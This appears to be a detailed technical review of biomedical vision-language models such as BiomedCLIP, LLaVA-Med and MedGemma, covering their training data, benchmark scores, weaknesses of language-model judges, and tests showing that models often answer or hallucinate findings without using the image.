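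Most of PMC-CLIP's performance comes from the contrastive loss. Training the model to fill in missing caption words also helps, but nearly all of the improvement in the top search result remains when the model can't use the image to fill them in. This is evidence against the idea that the task mainly teaches fine visual detail. Lin and colleagues interpret the text-only version as regularisation that keeps the text encoder from fitting the captions too closely. The image seems to matter more for skin lesions, but each result comes from a single training run, and the two-point difference could be partly due to chance.

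### BiomedCLIP

Zhang and colleagues built BiomedCLIP by changing CLIP's parts one at a time and keeping the changes that worked better on biomedical figures. Unlike PMC-CLIP, it has no fusion module and is not trained to predict masked words.

BiomedCLIP's biggest gains came from changes to how it handles text. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), which cuts off many captions. BiomedCLIP accepts 256, enough for 90% of the captions in PubMed Central. On a validation set of about 13,600 pairs, a model with a CLIP-style text encoder ranked the right caption first for 64.5% of images. Replacing the encoder with PubMedBERT raised this to 69.0%, and extending the input to 256 tokens raised it to 73.5%.

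The image encoder is a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, first trained on ordinary photographs. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues used patch dropout, which means that during training the encoder skips some of the small squares into which it divides each image. This is risky in medicine because, if the skipped squares contain a small nodule, the model learns to match the word "nodule" to an image in which no nodule is visible.

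In its main retrieval test, BiomedCLIP searched 725,739 image-text pairs and ranked the correct item first in over 56% of searches and in the top five in over 77%. On the smaller validation pool, it ranked the right caption first 83% of the time, compared with 12% for OpenAI's original CLIP. Specialised training clearly mattered, but it also had to be broad, because PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted on about 80,000 radiology pairs, did worse than CLIP itself on the large pool.

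Zero-shot classification was less impressive:

| Test | Question | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| PCam | Does this lymph node tissue contain metastatic cancer? | 73.4% accuracy |
| LC25000, lung | Which of three tissue types is this? | 65.2% accuracy |
| LC25000, colon | Cancer or normal tissue? | 93.0% accuracy |
| TCGA-TIL | Does this lung tissue contain tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes? | 67.0% AUC |
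| RSNA | Pneumonia or normal lung? | 79.0% accuracy |

These were the best average scores among the models Zhang and colleagues compared, but a test that misjudges more than a quarter of lymph node samples is too inaccurate to use. The strong colon result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its 10,000 images are altered copies of 500 originals. The RSNA score is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the films show pneumonia.

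Zhang and colleagues compared BiomedCLIP with BioViL, the chest X-ray model, using linear probing, which freezes the image encoder and trains only one simple layer on top of it with labelled examples. On RSNA, BiomedCLIP did better with 10% of the labels than BioViL did with all of them. BioViL's scores came from its own paper, so the conditions may have differed.

A later experiment also casts doubt on the explanation that BiomedCLIP won because of its varied training data. In *PhenoLIP*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on RSNA with several models under the same conditions. With all the labels, BiomedCLIP scored 84.0%, PMC-CLIP 83.8% and the general-purpose OpenCLIP 81.6%. PMC-CLIP nearly matched BiomedCLIP with about a tenth of the training data. A large share of the accuracy evidently comes from the labelled X-rays, regardless of what the encoder learned before.

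### Why retrieving a caption is not diagnosing

A model can find the right caption among 725,739 without recognising the disease in the image, because many other features of a figure can identify its caption. Suppose a composite figure combines a brain scan, a microscope slide with a particular stain and a bar chart. Very few captions mention all three, so a model can find the right one without recognising the tumour in the scan.

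Retrieval tests also differ from a doctor's task because the correct caption is always in the pool, whereas a doctor has to decide whether a finding is present, often in a patient whose scan looks normal.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, changes that improved retrieval did not always improve classification. When they raised the image resolution from 224 to 384 pixels, retrieval on the validation set improved by almost two points, but zero-shot classification got worse on all five tests and the average fell from 75.5 to 70.4. They chose the lower resolution. Increasing the batch size from 4,000 to 64,000 during training improved retrieval by more than three points but did not improve performance on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such large batches need more data and longer training. False negatives may also contribute, since a batch 16 times larger contains 16 times as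 many duplicates of each finding.

BioLoom showed the same pattern three years later. Its retrieval kept improving through 25 passes over the training data, but its classification accuracy peaked at ten and then declined.

A search tool for doctors would need to find similar patients, and matching a figure to its original caption is a poor substitute for that. *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026) describes a way to train models directly on clinical similarity. When one case report cites another, language models compare the two cases and pair images that share an imaging method, a body part and a diagnosis. Fine-tuning BiomedCLIP on these pairs improved its retrieval in every category tested, so its original training had left much clinical similarity unlearned.

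### How the two models rank today

Later models have beaten the 2023 scores, although BiomedCLIP still does surprisingly well in one respect. The table combines two comparisons from 2026, with the first two columns of results from Yang and colleagues and the last two from Liang and colleagues.

| Model | Zero-shot accuracy, 67 tasks | Right caption first, 15,000 figures | Zero-shot accuracy, seven groups of tests | Right caption in top ten, PhenoBench |
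|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-CLIP | 39.5% | 4.5% | 27.7% | 40.0% |
| BiomedCLIP | 42.2% | 69.8% | 27.4% | 32.9% |
| MedPMC-CLIP | 48.8% | 55.4% | – | – |
| PhenoLIP | – | – | 36.6% | 63.3% |
| BioLoom | 56.8% | 79.3% | – | – |

Random guessing would score 24.4% on the 67 tasks, so both older models do better than chance, but not by a lot. MedPMC-CLIP, which Kim and colleagues trained on cleaner image-text pairs from the literature, does clearly better, and BioLoom does better still. Size alone doesn't explain the order. MedSigLIP has 800 million parameters, about four times as many as BiomedCLIP, and scored 40.6%.

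The older models rank in opposite order in the two retrieval columns, and differences in their training data probably explain most of this. The 15,000 test images are whole figures from papers published in 2026, many with charts or diagrams. BiomedCLIP trained on whole figures, including charts, whereas PMC-CLIP saw mostly single medical panels. PhenoBench consists of medical images linked to particular abnormalities, which is closer to PMC-CLIP's training data. BiomedCLIP finds the right caption about 15 times as often as PMC-CLIP on the 2026 figures, yet it is less than three points ahead in classification. Liang and colleagues may have used different versions of PMC-CLIP for these two tests, since they list a larger image encoder for retrieval than for classification.

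BiomedCLIP's 69.8% is second only to BioLoom's result on those figures. The papers appeared years after BiomedCLIP was trained, so leaked test images can't explain its score. BioLoom's lead is also fair, because the table uses the captions from the papers themselves. Yang and colleagues report separate scores with short captions written by the same Gemini model that wrote BioLoom's training descriptions.

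PhenoLIP still depends on BiomedCLIP for its initial image encoder. Liang and colleagues then trained it on about 525,000 image-caption pairs linked to a standard catalogue of human abnormalities, with a text encoder that had learned the catalogue's definitions, synonyms and hierarchy. PhenoLIP's gain is 9.15 points over BiomedCLIP and 8.85 over PMC-CLIP, although the paper's abstract gives 8.85 as the gain over BiomedCLIP. In PhenoBench, even PhenoLIP identifies the right abnormality from a list of more than 1,000 only 10.8% of the time, compared with about 8% for BiomedCLIP and PMC-CLIP.

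Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Biomedical Vision-Language Expertise*, first trained MMKD-CLIP on 2.9 million image-caption pairs from clinical imaging and microscopy, then trained it to imitate the embeddings of nine earlier models, including PMC-CLIP and BiomedCLIP. An earlier model served as a teacher for a given pair only if it confidently picked the right caption over four wrong ones. MMKD-CLIP had the highest zero-shot AUC for seven of nine image types, beating the runner-up by 0.2 to 3.3 points.

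The imitation contributed little to this, as MMKD-CLIP's average AUC over 38 datasets was 84.8% with it and 84.3% without it. Retrieval remained poor on a mixed clinical collection, where the right caption ranked first less than 1% of the time. On SLAKE, PMC-CLIP came second with 79.8%, and the top model's 80.2% was well within the margin of error. PMC-CLIP's score was also more than four points below the one Lin and colleagues had reported for it, which shows how much these results depend on how researchers adapt a model to the questions.

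The averages are least reassuring for radiology. In Yang and colleagues' tests, BiomedCLIP scored 55.4% on radiology tasks and PMC-CLIP 53.9%, while OpenCLIP, which was trained on general web images, scored 64.9%. BioLoom didn't beat OpenCLIP either. Liang and colleagues also found OpenCLIP slightly ahead of both BiomedCLIP and PMC-CLIP. This may be partly because a model can raise its accuracy by favouring the more common answer. When the MedCLIP team tested the original CLIP on a pneumonia set with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, it scored 50%, no better than chance.

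## LLaVA-Med and later models that answer questions about images

BiomedCLIP reduces a whole X-ray to one embedding, which is enough to score a caption but not to write about the film. LLaVA-Med keeps more of the image. Its encoder divides the picture into 256 small squares and produces a separate list of 1,024 numbers for each. The language model can't use these lists directly, because it represents each word by a list of 4,096 numbers and learned to use those numbers without any images. The projection layer converts one kind of list into the other with a single matrix, W:

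$$h_j = W z_j$$

Here z describes square j, and h is a list of numbers as long as the list that represents a word. W contains about 4.2 million numbers, less than 0.1% of the language model's 7 billion parameters. The language model then processes the 256 converted squares and the words of the question as one sequence.

Li (2023), in *Large Multimodal Models*, a tutorial by LLaVA-Med's lead author, describes the usual training objective for such models. The model has to predict each word w of a correct answer from the image, the question q and the earlier words of the answer:

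$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(w_t \mid h_1, \dots, h_{256}, q, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

This formula does not require the prediction to come from the image. After "endotracheal", the next word is almost certainly "tube", whatever the X-ray shows. A model can therefore lower its loss by learning what reports on intensive-care patients usually contain, without getting better at reading X-rays.

### Captions first, then conversations

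Li and colleagues built LLaVA-Med from LLaVA, which could already chat about ordinary photographs. They trained it in two stages, which together took less than 15 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

The caption stage used 600,000 image-caption pairs from PMC-15M. Each image came with a request to describe it, and the caption served as the correct answer. Training changed only the projection matrix, while the image encoder and the language model stayed frozen.

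The conversation stage was instruction tuning, meaning further training on example requests and good replies. It used conversations covering 60,000 single-panel images: chest X-rays, CT and MRI scans, microscope slides and photographs of tissue. This stage updated both the projection and the language model. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so if it misses a faint fracture, neither stage can correct the error.

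On its own, the caption stage made the model worse. LLaVA averaged 35.2% across the open and closed questions of VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA, but after one pass through the captions the average fell to 13.3%. On the closed VQA-RAD questions, where guessing gets about half right, it scored 12.5%. Li and colleagues explain that training only on describing images may have made the model lose its ability to follow other instructions. But the language model itself hadn't changed, so the new image inputs alone must have been enough to stop it from answering the question. This matters for security because anyone who can alter an image can alter those inputs.

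Most of the improvement came from the conversations. A version trained without the captions averaged 42.5% on the same questions, compared with 41.2% for the version trained in both stages.

### GPT-4 wrote the conversations without seeing the images

GPT-4 wrote all the conversations from text alone, because the version that accepts images wasn't yet publicly available. For each image it received only the caption and, in the final version of the data, the sentences in the article that mention the figure. Its instructions were to write as if it could see the image, to ask about visual features and to avoid words such as "caption". LLaVA's training data, which used ordinary photographs, was made in a similar way. But as Li explains, GPT-4 also received the coordinates of the objects in those photographs, which it didn't have for the medical figures.

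An example from Li and colleagues shows how unsupported detail can enter a conversation written by GPT-4. The image is a chest CT from an article comparing mechanical and cancer-related spine pain. The caption describes a large cavitating lesion (a mass with a hollow centre) in the right upper lobe as the patient's primary malignant lesion, and a sentence in the article places it at the back of the lobe. In the conversation, the user asks where the lesion is, and the assistant gives that location, which a radiologist could check on the scan. When the user asks for more explanation, the assistant says that infections such as tuberculosis can also cause cavities, but that this scan suggests cancer and fast-growing cancer cells may have destroyed the tissue inside.

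The mention of cancer came from the caption, written by people who already knew the diagnosis. The remarks about tuberculosis and dying tissue came from GPT-4's general knowledge. The assistant adds that only further tests such as a biopsy could confirm cancer, but GPT-4 had been instructed to give no diagnostic information at all. LLaVA-Med then trains on this reply as the correct response to the image. With enough similar examples, the model could learn to suggest cancer whenever it detects a cavity, even in a patient with tuberculosis.

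Early versions of the data contained many hallucinated examples, which the team removed using a growing list of keywords. A keyword filter can't check whether a plausible sentence matches the scan.

Later teams could generate training data with models that accept images. *Aloe-Vision* (Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) describes PubMedVision, a dataset of 1.3 million question-answer pairs about 915,000 images, some of them from PMC-OA and LLaVA-Med's data. GPT-4V produced the pairs with access to the images, though it could still misread them.

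### A chat test graded by GPT-4

To test LLaVA-Med as a chatbot, Li and colleagues prepared 193 questions about 50 unseen images from PMC-15M. GPT-4 wrote 143 of them in the same way as the training conversations, and the other 50 asked for a detailed description. GPT-4 also answered every question, again using the caption and the article text. It then marked its own answers and LLaVA-Med's from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. LLaVA-Med's score is its marks as a percentage of GPT-4's.

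| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| LLaVA | 36.1 |
| Caption stage only | 23.3 |
| Both stages, 10,000 images with conversations | 39.9 |
| Both stages, 60,000 images, conversations from captions alone | 49.4 |
| Both stages, 60,000 images, conversations from captions and article text | 50.2 |

A score of 50.2 means that GPT-4 gave LLaVA-Med's answers about half the marks it gave its own, not that half the answers were right. If GPT-4 gave itself an 8 and LLaVA-Med a 4, the score would be 50, and a mark of 4 could go to a short correct answer or a long and partly wrong one. Plain LLaVA scored 85.1 in a similar test on ordinary photographs, according to Li's tutorial.

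The design also favours LLaVA-Med over LLaVA. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA-Med's training conversations, most of the test questions and all the reference answers, then judged the results, so a model that had learned to write like GPT-4 had an advantage whether or not it read the images better. Li and colleagues state in their code repository's instructions that they treat GPT-4's answers as ground truth. But GPT-4 never saw the images, so it could not confirm a correct observation that the caption left out, and it gave LLaVA-Med credit for guessing a detail that happened to be in the caption.

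The extra conversations probably taught the model some content as well as GPT-4's style. Ten thousand examples should be plenty to learn the style, yet the score rose by another 9.5 points when the number went from 10,000 to 60,000. Part of that content may have been only what captions tend to mention.

### When a language model is a good judge

Researchers still use language models as judges because the older way of scoring free text works poorly. *ROUGE-L*, a common measure, is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026), which tests plain-language explanations of medical images, reports a ROUGE-L of 17.0 for LLaVA-Med and 17.4 for Claude Opus 4.7, a much newer general-purpose model. On a second measure, which covers the type of image, anatomy, findings, factual accuracy and readability, LLaVA-Med scores 23.9 and Claude Opus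 4.7 scores 64.1.

Judges do better when they have a reliable reference answer and only need to decide whether a reply matches it. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a test about CT and MRI scans, reports that its judge agreed with human graders in 90.6% of cases. That figure is inflated because one verdict is much more common than the other. The paper's Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, is 0.72, which implies that the judge and graders would have agreed about 66% of the time by chance. A judge that is wrong in nearly one case in ten can separate a good model from a bad one, but not two models whose scores differ by a couple of points.

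Guasch-Martí and colleagues had three language models grade answers and took the majority verdict. Experts graded the same answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect by comparing them with the official exam answers. Agreement among the experts was 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it was 0.81 with the models' verdict included. So the models' majority verdict differed from the experts' grades no more than the experts' grades differed from one another. But all the answers came from one model, and Guasch-Martí and colleagues warn that language models used as judges may favour longer answers.

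Neither result vindicates LLaVA-Med's chat test, where the judge had no expert answer to go by and combined four qualities in one mark.

### Fine-tuned scores and zero-shot scores

Li and colleagues' best-known results are for visual question answering after fine-tuning, when LLaVA-Med had already trained on questions from each dataset. Its zero-shot scores are much lower.

| Questions | LLaVA, zero-shot | LLaVA-Med, zero-shot | LLaVA, fine-tuned | LLaVA-Med, fine-tuned |
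|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD, closed | 59.2% | 61.4% | 65.1% | 84.2% |
| VQA-RAD, open | 20.7% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 61.5% |
| SLAKE, closed | 50.2% | 52.2% | 63.2% | 85.3% |
| SLAKE, open | 26.8% | 39.2% | 78.2% | 83.1% |
| PathVQA, closed | 45.7% | 54.1% | 63.2% | 91.2% |
| PathVQA, open | 8.7% | 12.3% | 7.7% | 38.0% |

Without fine-tuning, LLaVA-Med correctly answers six more of the 272 closed VQA-RAD questions than LLaVA, a difference well within the margin of error. Its score of 54.1% on the closed PathVQA questions is a real improvement, because the test has 3,391 of them, but it's only slightly better than guessing. The clearest zero-shot gains are on open questions, where extra words in a reply don't lower the score.

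Fine-tuned LLaVA-Med scored 84.2% on VQA-RAD, 19 points above fine-tuned LLaVA, after 15 passes through the training questions. After three passes it scored only 66.5%, about the same as LLaVA, and on the closed SLAKE questions it scored 64.2% against LLaVA's 63.2%. The results table doesn't give the number of passes for LLaVA. If LLaVA also had three, most of LLaVA-Med's lead on VQA-RAD comes from longer fine-tuning and not medical knowledge. Longer fine-tuning can't explain the PathVQA result, where LLaVA-Med already scored 89.2% after three passes.

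Two models outperformed fine-tuned LLaVA-Med on the closed SLAKE questions. BiomedCLIP answered 89.7% correctly, and M2I2, another model that picks from a list of answers, got 91.1%.

Replacing the standard CLIP encoder with BiomedCLIP's, which was trained on 15 million biomedical figures, raised LLaVA-Med's fine-tuned average from 73.9% to 75.4% after nine passes and its zero-shot average from 41.2% to 42.2%. These gains are small, so the encoder's training was probably not the main limit on LLaVA-Med's performance.

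### LLaVA-Med against its own starting point

Another weakness of the zero-shot comparison with LLaVA is that models respond differently to the wording and layout of a question. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) corrected for this in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They compared LLaVA-Med with the exact version of LLaVA it came from on closed questions from eight datasets: VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA and five medical subjects from the MMMU benchmark. For each model separately, they tried up to 11 question formats on validation questions and kept the best. They also removed repeated questions from VQA-RAD and counted a difference as a win only if it was statistically significant.

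LLaVA-Med won on one dataset, tied on five and lost on two. The results were the same when the models got three worked examples before each question. The ties are weak evidence that the models are equally good, because the five MMMU subjects had only 25 test questions each. A score on 25 questions has a margin of error of almost 20 points, so ties were likely anyway. But a big difference from medical training should have shown on the three larger datasets.

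Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison, deliberately making it less rigorous. They tested both models with the format that suited the medical model and ignored statistical significance. Across LLaVA-Med and a second medical model, Med-Flamingo, the zero-shot win rate rose from 6.3% (one of 16 comparisons) to 62.5% (ten of 16). Many papers that announce a new medical model make comparisons of this kind.

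Jeong and colleagues suggest that the medical training added so little because the general-purpose models had probably already been trained on much of the same literature. Common collections of training text include PubMed articles. They didn't test open-ended questions or fine-tuning, where Li and colleagues found their largest gains.

*How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) reports that LLaVA-v1.6, a later general-purpose version of LLaVA, averaged 48.5% on closed questions from four datasets, compared with 45.4% for LLaVA-Med. LLaVA-Med scored higher on PathVQA (56.8% to 47.9%) and on a second group of tests (36.9% to 33.1%).

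Microsoft replaced the original model in May 2024 with LLaVA-Med v1.5, which uses Mistral-7B as its language model. Microsoft calls the new version "significantly better" in the repository. It is also easier to install, because users no longer have to combine the release with a separate copy of the original language model. A score for "LLaVA-Med" can refer to either version. RadImageNet-VQA tested v1.5, which named the disease correctly in 10.2% of open questions, compared with 9.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model of the same size.

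### The newer medical models

The main open successors are Lingshu and Hulu-Med, both from 2025, and Google's MedGemma family. All three show much more medical knowledge than LLaVA-Med on MedQA, a text-only test of medical exam questions. *Hulu-Med* (2025) reports scores of 42.0% for LLaVA-Med, 56.2% for the first MedGemma, 63.3% for Lingshu-7B and 73.5% for Hulu-Med-7B. Google's own figure for a model of the same size as that MedGemma is 64.4%, so a gap of eight points between papers may come from the test set-up alone.

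MedGemma also differs from LLaVA-Med in its image inputs and training data. According to *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the model has 4 billion parameters and receives images at 896 by 896 pixels, 16 times as many pixels as LLaVA-Med. It can take up to 85 slices of a CT or MRI study at once. If a study has more, the software selects evenly spaced slices, so a small lesion could fall between them. Google added hospital data for this version, including about 606,000 chest X-ray examples from India, 283,000 CT and 168,000 MRI examples from a US network, and 336,000 pathology slides with diagnoses. These are close to what doctors work with, unlike the journal figures LLaVA-Med learned from.

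Google released MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026 (Mohta and Golden, 2026, *Introducing MedGemma 2*). It comes in a 26-billion-parameter version for hospital servers and a smaller one that runs offline on phones and laptops, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*. Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026) reports that the small version scores 82.3% on MedQA, up from 69.1% for its predecessor. MedQA has no images, so this score does not measure how well the model reads scans.

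RadImageNet-VQA compares models on CT and MRI, with nine scores per model covering anatomy, abnormalities and diseases in several question formats. MedGemma-4B averages 62.3%, Lingshu-7B 60.4%, the general-purpose LLaVA-OneVision 57.5% and LLaVA-Med v1.5 46.1%. The paper gives MedGemma's average as 51.5%, which would put it below LLaVA-OneVision, but that figure doesn't match the nine scores printed beside it. MedGemma scored highest of these models on open-ended questions about disease, with 30.6%.

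Guasch-Martí and colleagues compared larger models under identical settings, including their own Aloe-Vision and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. By late 2026, GPT-5.2 was no longer OpenAI's newest model.

| Model | Type | New exam questions, multiple choice | New exam questions, open | OmniMedVQA | PathMMU | SLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | General | 80.6 | 74.6 | 67.7 | 68.6 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | General | 71.5 | 43.8 | 78.5 | 62.3 | 75.1 |
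| Lingshu-32B | Medical | 64.9 | 42.3 | 83.5 | 67.6 | 87.3 |
| Hulu-Med-32B | Medical | 63.6 | 48.5 | 84.9 | 69.9 | 85.5 |
| Aloe-Vision-72B | Medical | 77.6 | 49.6 | 81.8 | 71.5 | 67.7 |

The ranking depends on the test. Lingshu and Hulu-Med beat GPT-5.2 by about 16 points on OmniMedVQA, a collection of older public image datasets, but trail it by about as much on the new multiple-choice questions. One likely reason is overlap between training data and tests. Both models trained on SLAKE's training questions, and Guasch-Martí and colleagues say this largely explains the models' lead on SLAKE. Aloe-Vision, which did not train on SLAKE, scores nearly 20 points lower than Lingshu on it.

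The new questions come from Spain's 2020 to 2024 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine and nursing, so medical models are less likely to have trained on them. They also depend more on medical knowledge and reasoning, which suits a large general-purpose model. With only 301 questions, GPT-5.2's three-point lead over Aloe-Vision in the multiple-choice part could be chance, but its 25-point lead on the open questions is too large to be chance.

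### Does medical specialisation still pay?

The cleanest evidence comes from comparing a medical model with the general-purpose model it started from. Guasch-Martí and colleagues built Aloe-Vision-7B from Qwen2-VL-7B. It beat the original on six of seven medical image tests and scored 5.2 points higher on average across all seven. Their 72-billion-parameter version gained 4.1 points on average. Both results are better than those Jeong and colleagues found for LLaVA-Med, perhaps because the Aloe-Vision team used much more data, mixed in general material and removed over half a million poor examples. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compared 18 models, paired by family, and also found the specialists generally ahead before any further fine-tuning.

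But Qwen3-VL-8B, a later general-purpose model of about the same size, beat Aloe-Vision-7B on six of the same seven tests. A team that specialises a model may therefore have to do so again whenever a better general-purpose model comes out. In MEDLAYXPLAIN's test of plain-language explanations, the medical model Lingshu-32B scored 53.4, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 52.1 with less than a quarter of the parameters.

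Specialisation seems to help most on routine image-reading tasks for which the developer has a lot of hospital data. Google's own results for MedGemma 1.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, its much larger general-purpose model, show this:

| Task | MedGemma 1.5 (4B) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings, MIMIC-CXR (F1) | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Chest X-ray findings, CheXpert (F1) | 48.2 | 51.2 |
| Diabetic eye disease (accuracy) | 76.8 | 63.4 |
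| Pathology, multiple choice (accuracy) | 70.0 | 59.1 |
| Skin conditions, multiple choice (accuracy) | 73.5 | 84.0 |
| MRI studies (accuracy) | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| VQA-RAD (word-level F1) | 48.1 | 60.9 |
| Expert-level questions, with and without images (accuracy) | 26.4 | 74.4 |

MedGemma wins four of these eight comparisons despite its small size. Its medical training clearly helped, since Gemma 3 4B, the general-purpose model of the same size and design, scored only 51.1% on the MRI studies. But Gemini is almost three times as accurate on questions that require reasoning about a case.

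This comparison probably favors MedGemma. Google's team adjusted the prompts by hand to suit MedGemma and notes that changes in wording sometimes had a significant effect, the problem Jeong and colleagues had exposed. The studies in the MRI test also come from the same US network that supplied the training data. MedGemma does worst on the expert-level questions, which are the only ones in this table that the report marks as coming from a source unlike the model's training data.

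A hospital may still prefer a small medical model because it can run the model on its own computers without sending scans to an outside company. But if the hospital's scanners and patients differ from those in the training data, the model may not match the scores in Google's table, so the hospital would need to test it on its own images alongside a current general-purpose model.

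## Errors on images nobody has tampered with

A model can answer a question about an X-ray correctly without using the X-ray. If most patients in a test have fluid around the lungs (an effusion), a model that always answers yes when asked about it will score well. Researchers test for this by changing the image and keeping the question the same.

### Answers that come from the question

The simplest test is to remove the image. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) describes a test that replaces the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with blank placeholders. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, report that removing the images lowered accuracy by 27.9% for GPT-4o but by less than 9% for three other models.

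Such results are hard to interpret because they depend on how a model responds when the image contains no relevant information. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced chest X-rays with a photograph of a cat, the models that normally use the X-ray produced either a refusal or an answer that the finding was absent, so their accuracy depended only on how many of the correct answers were "no".

A better test replaces the X-ray with another patient's. Suppose the first patient has an effusion and the model answers that there is one. If the model relies on the X-ray, it should keep its answer when the second patient also has an effusion and change it otherwise. Lotfinia and colleagues ran both swaps on 1,852 yes/no questions about MIMIC-CXR X-rays. The last column below comes from an overlapping set of questions that need the image. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on questions whose answer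 is yes and the accuracy on those whose answer is no, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Model | Correct answers kept, new patient has the same label | Correct answers changed, new patient has the opposite label | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 (119B) | 86.4% | 15.0% | 48.9% |
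| MedGemma 1.5 (4B) | 76.1% | 53.5% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 77.7% | 53.6% | 63.4% |

All 2,513 of LLaVA-Med's usable answers in the audit were yes. It still scored 59.7% on the questions about findings because the finding was present in about 60% of them. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, answering yes every time would score 100%, and a version of MedGemma given only the question text scored 91.8%.

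LLaVA-Med's behaviour depends partly on how the question is worded. When the question was shorter, the model mostly returned nothing, and the scoring software counted its few answers as "no" only because it found that word in sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number". The three newest models in the table that use the image are clearly better, but when a new film should reverse an answer they initially got right, they still repeat that answer about half the time.

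Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. On 100 films that two radiologists read as well, this changed between 20.5% and 27.7% of these three models' correct answers, compared with 38.4% of one radiologist's and 13.3% of the other's. The rest of a film often contains enough information to answer correctly, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that a model ignored the finding.

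In *Worse than Random?*, Yan, He and colleagues (2024) had already found signs of the problem in both versions of LLaVA-Med. They paired each question about something real in the image with a question about something invented, such as a disease the patient didn't have. Their strict score gives a model credit only if it answers all the questions of one type about an image correctly. LLaVA-Med v1.5 answered 68.4% of individual questions correctly, but only 40.2% under the strict score. The original LLaVA-Med fell from 52.3% to 17.9% and GPT-4o from 76.3% to 55.6%.

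Part of that drop is expected, because a model that gets 68% of questions right, with its errors scattered at random, gets both halves of a pair right only 47% of the time. More worryingly, LLaVA-Med v1.5 scored 21.9% on specific diseases, below the 35.7% expected from guessing. A model can fall below chance if it tends to give the same answer to both halves of a pair, because one of them is then always wrong. Some of the invented diseases may actually have been present in the images, since most of the labels came from captions, which leave findings out. But two reviewers found about 98% of a sample of the questions and answers correct, so missing findings can't explain much of the result.

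One remedy was to have the model describe the image before answering. This raised LLaVA-Med v1.5's strict score from 40.2% to 54.6%, almost level with GPT-4o, but lowered GPT-4o's own score by 3.6 points. Later, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) proposed a training method, CORAL, which finds images that look alike but have different labels and discourages the model from giving them the same answer.

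Larger models have the same problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models about images that they had not attached. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. When repeatedly asked to diagnose missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases far more often than it called the image normal. If a skin photograph fails to upload, a model could therefore still diagnose melanoma.

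Asadi and colleagues also divided each model's benchmark accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Four leading models averaged 70% to 80%. This measure exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, for example, a model that scores 70% with images and 50% by guessing gets 71%. Their next experiment provides stronger evidence. They trained a small text-only model on the questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On unseen questions, it beat every leading model they compared, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions evidently contain clues to the answers.

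Better question sets can remove many of the clues that let models answer from the text alone. *RadImageNet-VQA* reports accuracy of only 2% to 10% on open questions without images, compared with 11.5% to 33% in its text-only tests on VQA-RAD and SLAKE. A fairer test doesn't ensure that a model uses the image, however. In *PSF-Med* (2026), MedGemma-27B gave the same answer with and without the image 84% to 89% of the time.

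### Findings that aren't there

A hallucination rate depends heavily on what researchers count. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For each X-ray, they asked for a description, a yes/no answer about one finding and a list of possible diagnoses. Software then compared the findings in each reply with 12 labels extracted from the radiologist's report, accounting for negations such as "no evidence of". A reply counted as a hallucination if it included a finding that wasn't in the labels or left out one that was.

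Omissions are errors, but they aren't hallucinations in the usual sense of unsupported statements. Normal films give a cleaner measure of hallucination because they have no labelled findings to omit.

| Model | Replies with an error, all films | Replies with an error, normal films | Errors on yes/no questions | Balanced accuracy on yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 7.6% | 27.6% | 74.1% |
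| GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | 54.0% | 29.8% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 89.1% | 20.8% | 52.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (7B) | 67.1% | 69.3% | 20.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 82.3% | 43.4% | 65.0% | 54.8% |

BiomedCLIP rarely reports a finding on a normal film. Wang and Li had it report a finding only when the similarity score passed a threshold. Most of its errors were missed findings, and a lower threshold would have prevented some of these but caused more false alarms.

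The high error rates for the generative models are partly due to the prompts. Asking for possible diagnoses encourages a model to list diseases even when the film is normal, and almost every reply to that request contained an error. On yes/no questions, Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT had the lowest error rates, about 21%, but always answering yes would give the same rate because yes was the correct answer to 79% of the questions. Measured by balanced accuracy, LLaVA-NeXT did no better than always answering yes, and Gemini 3 Flash did hardly better.

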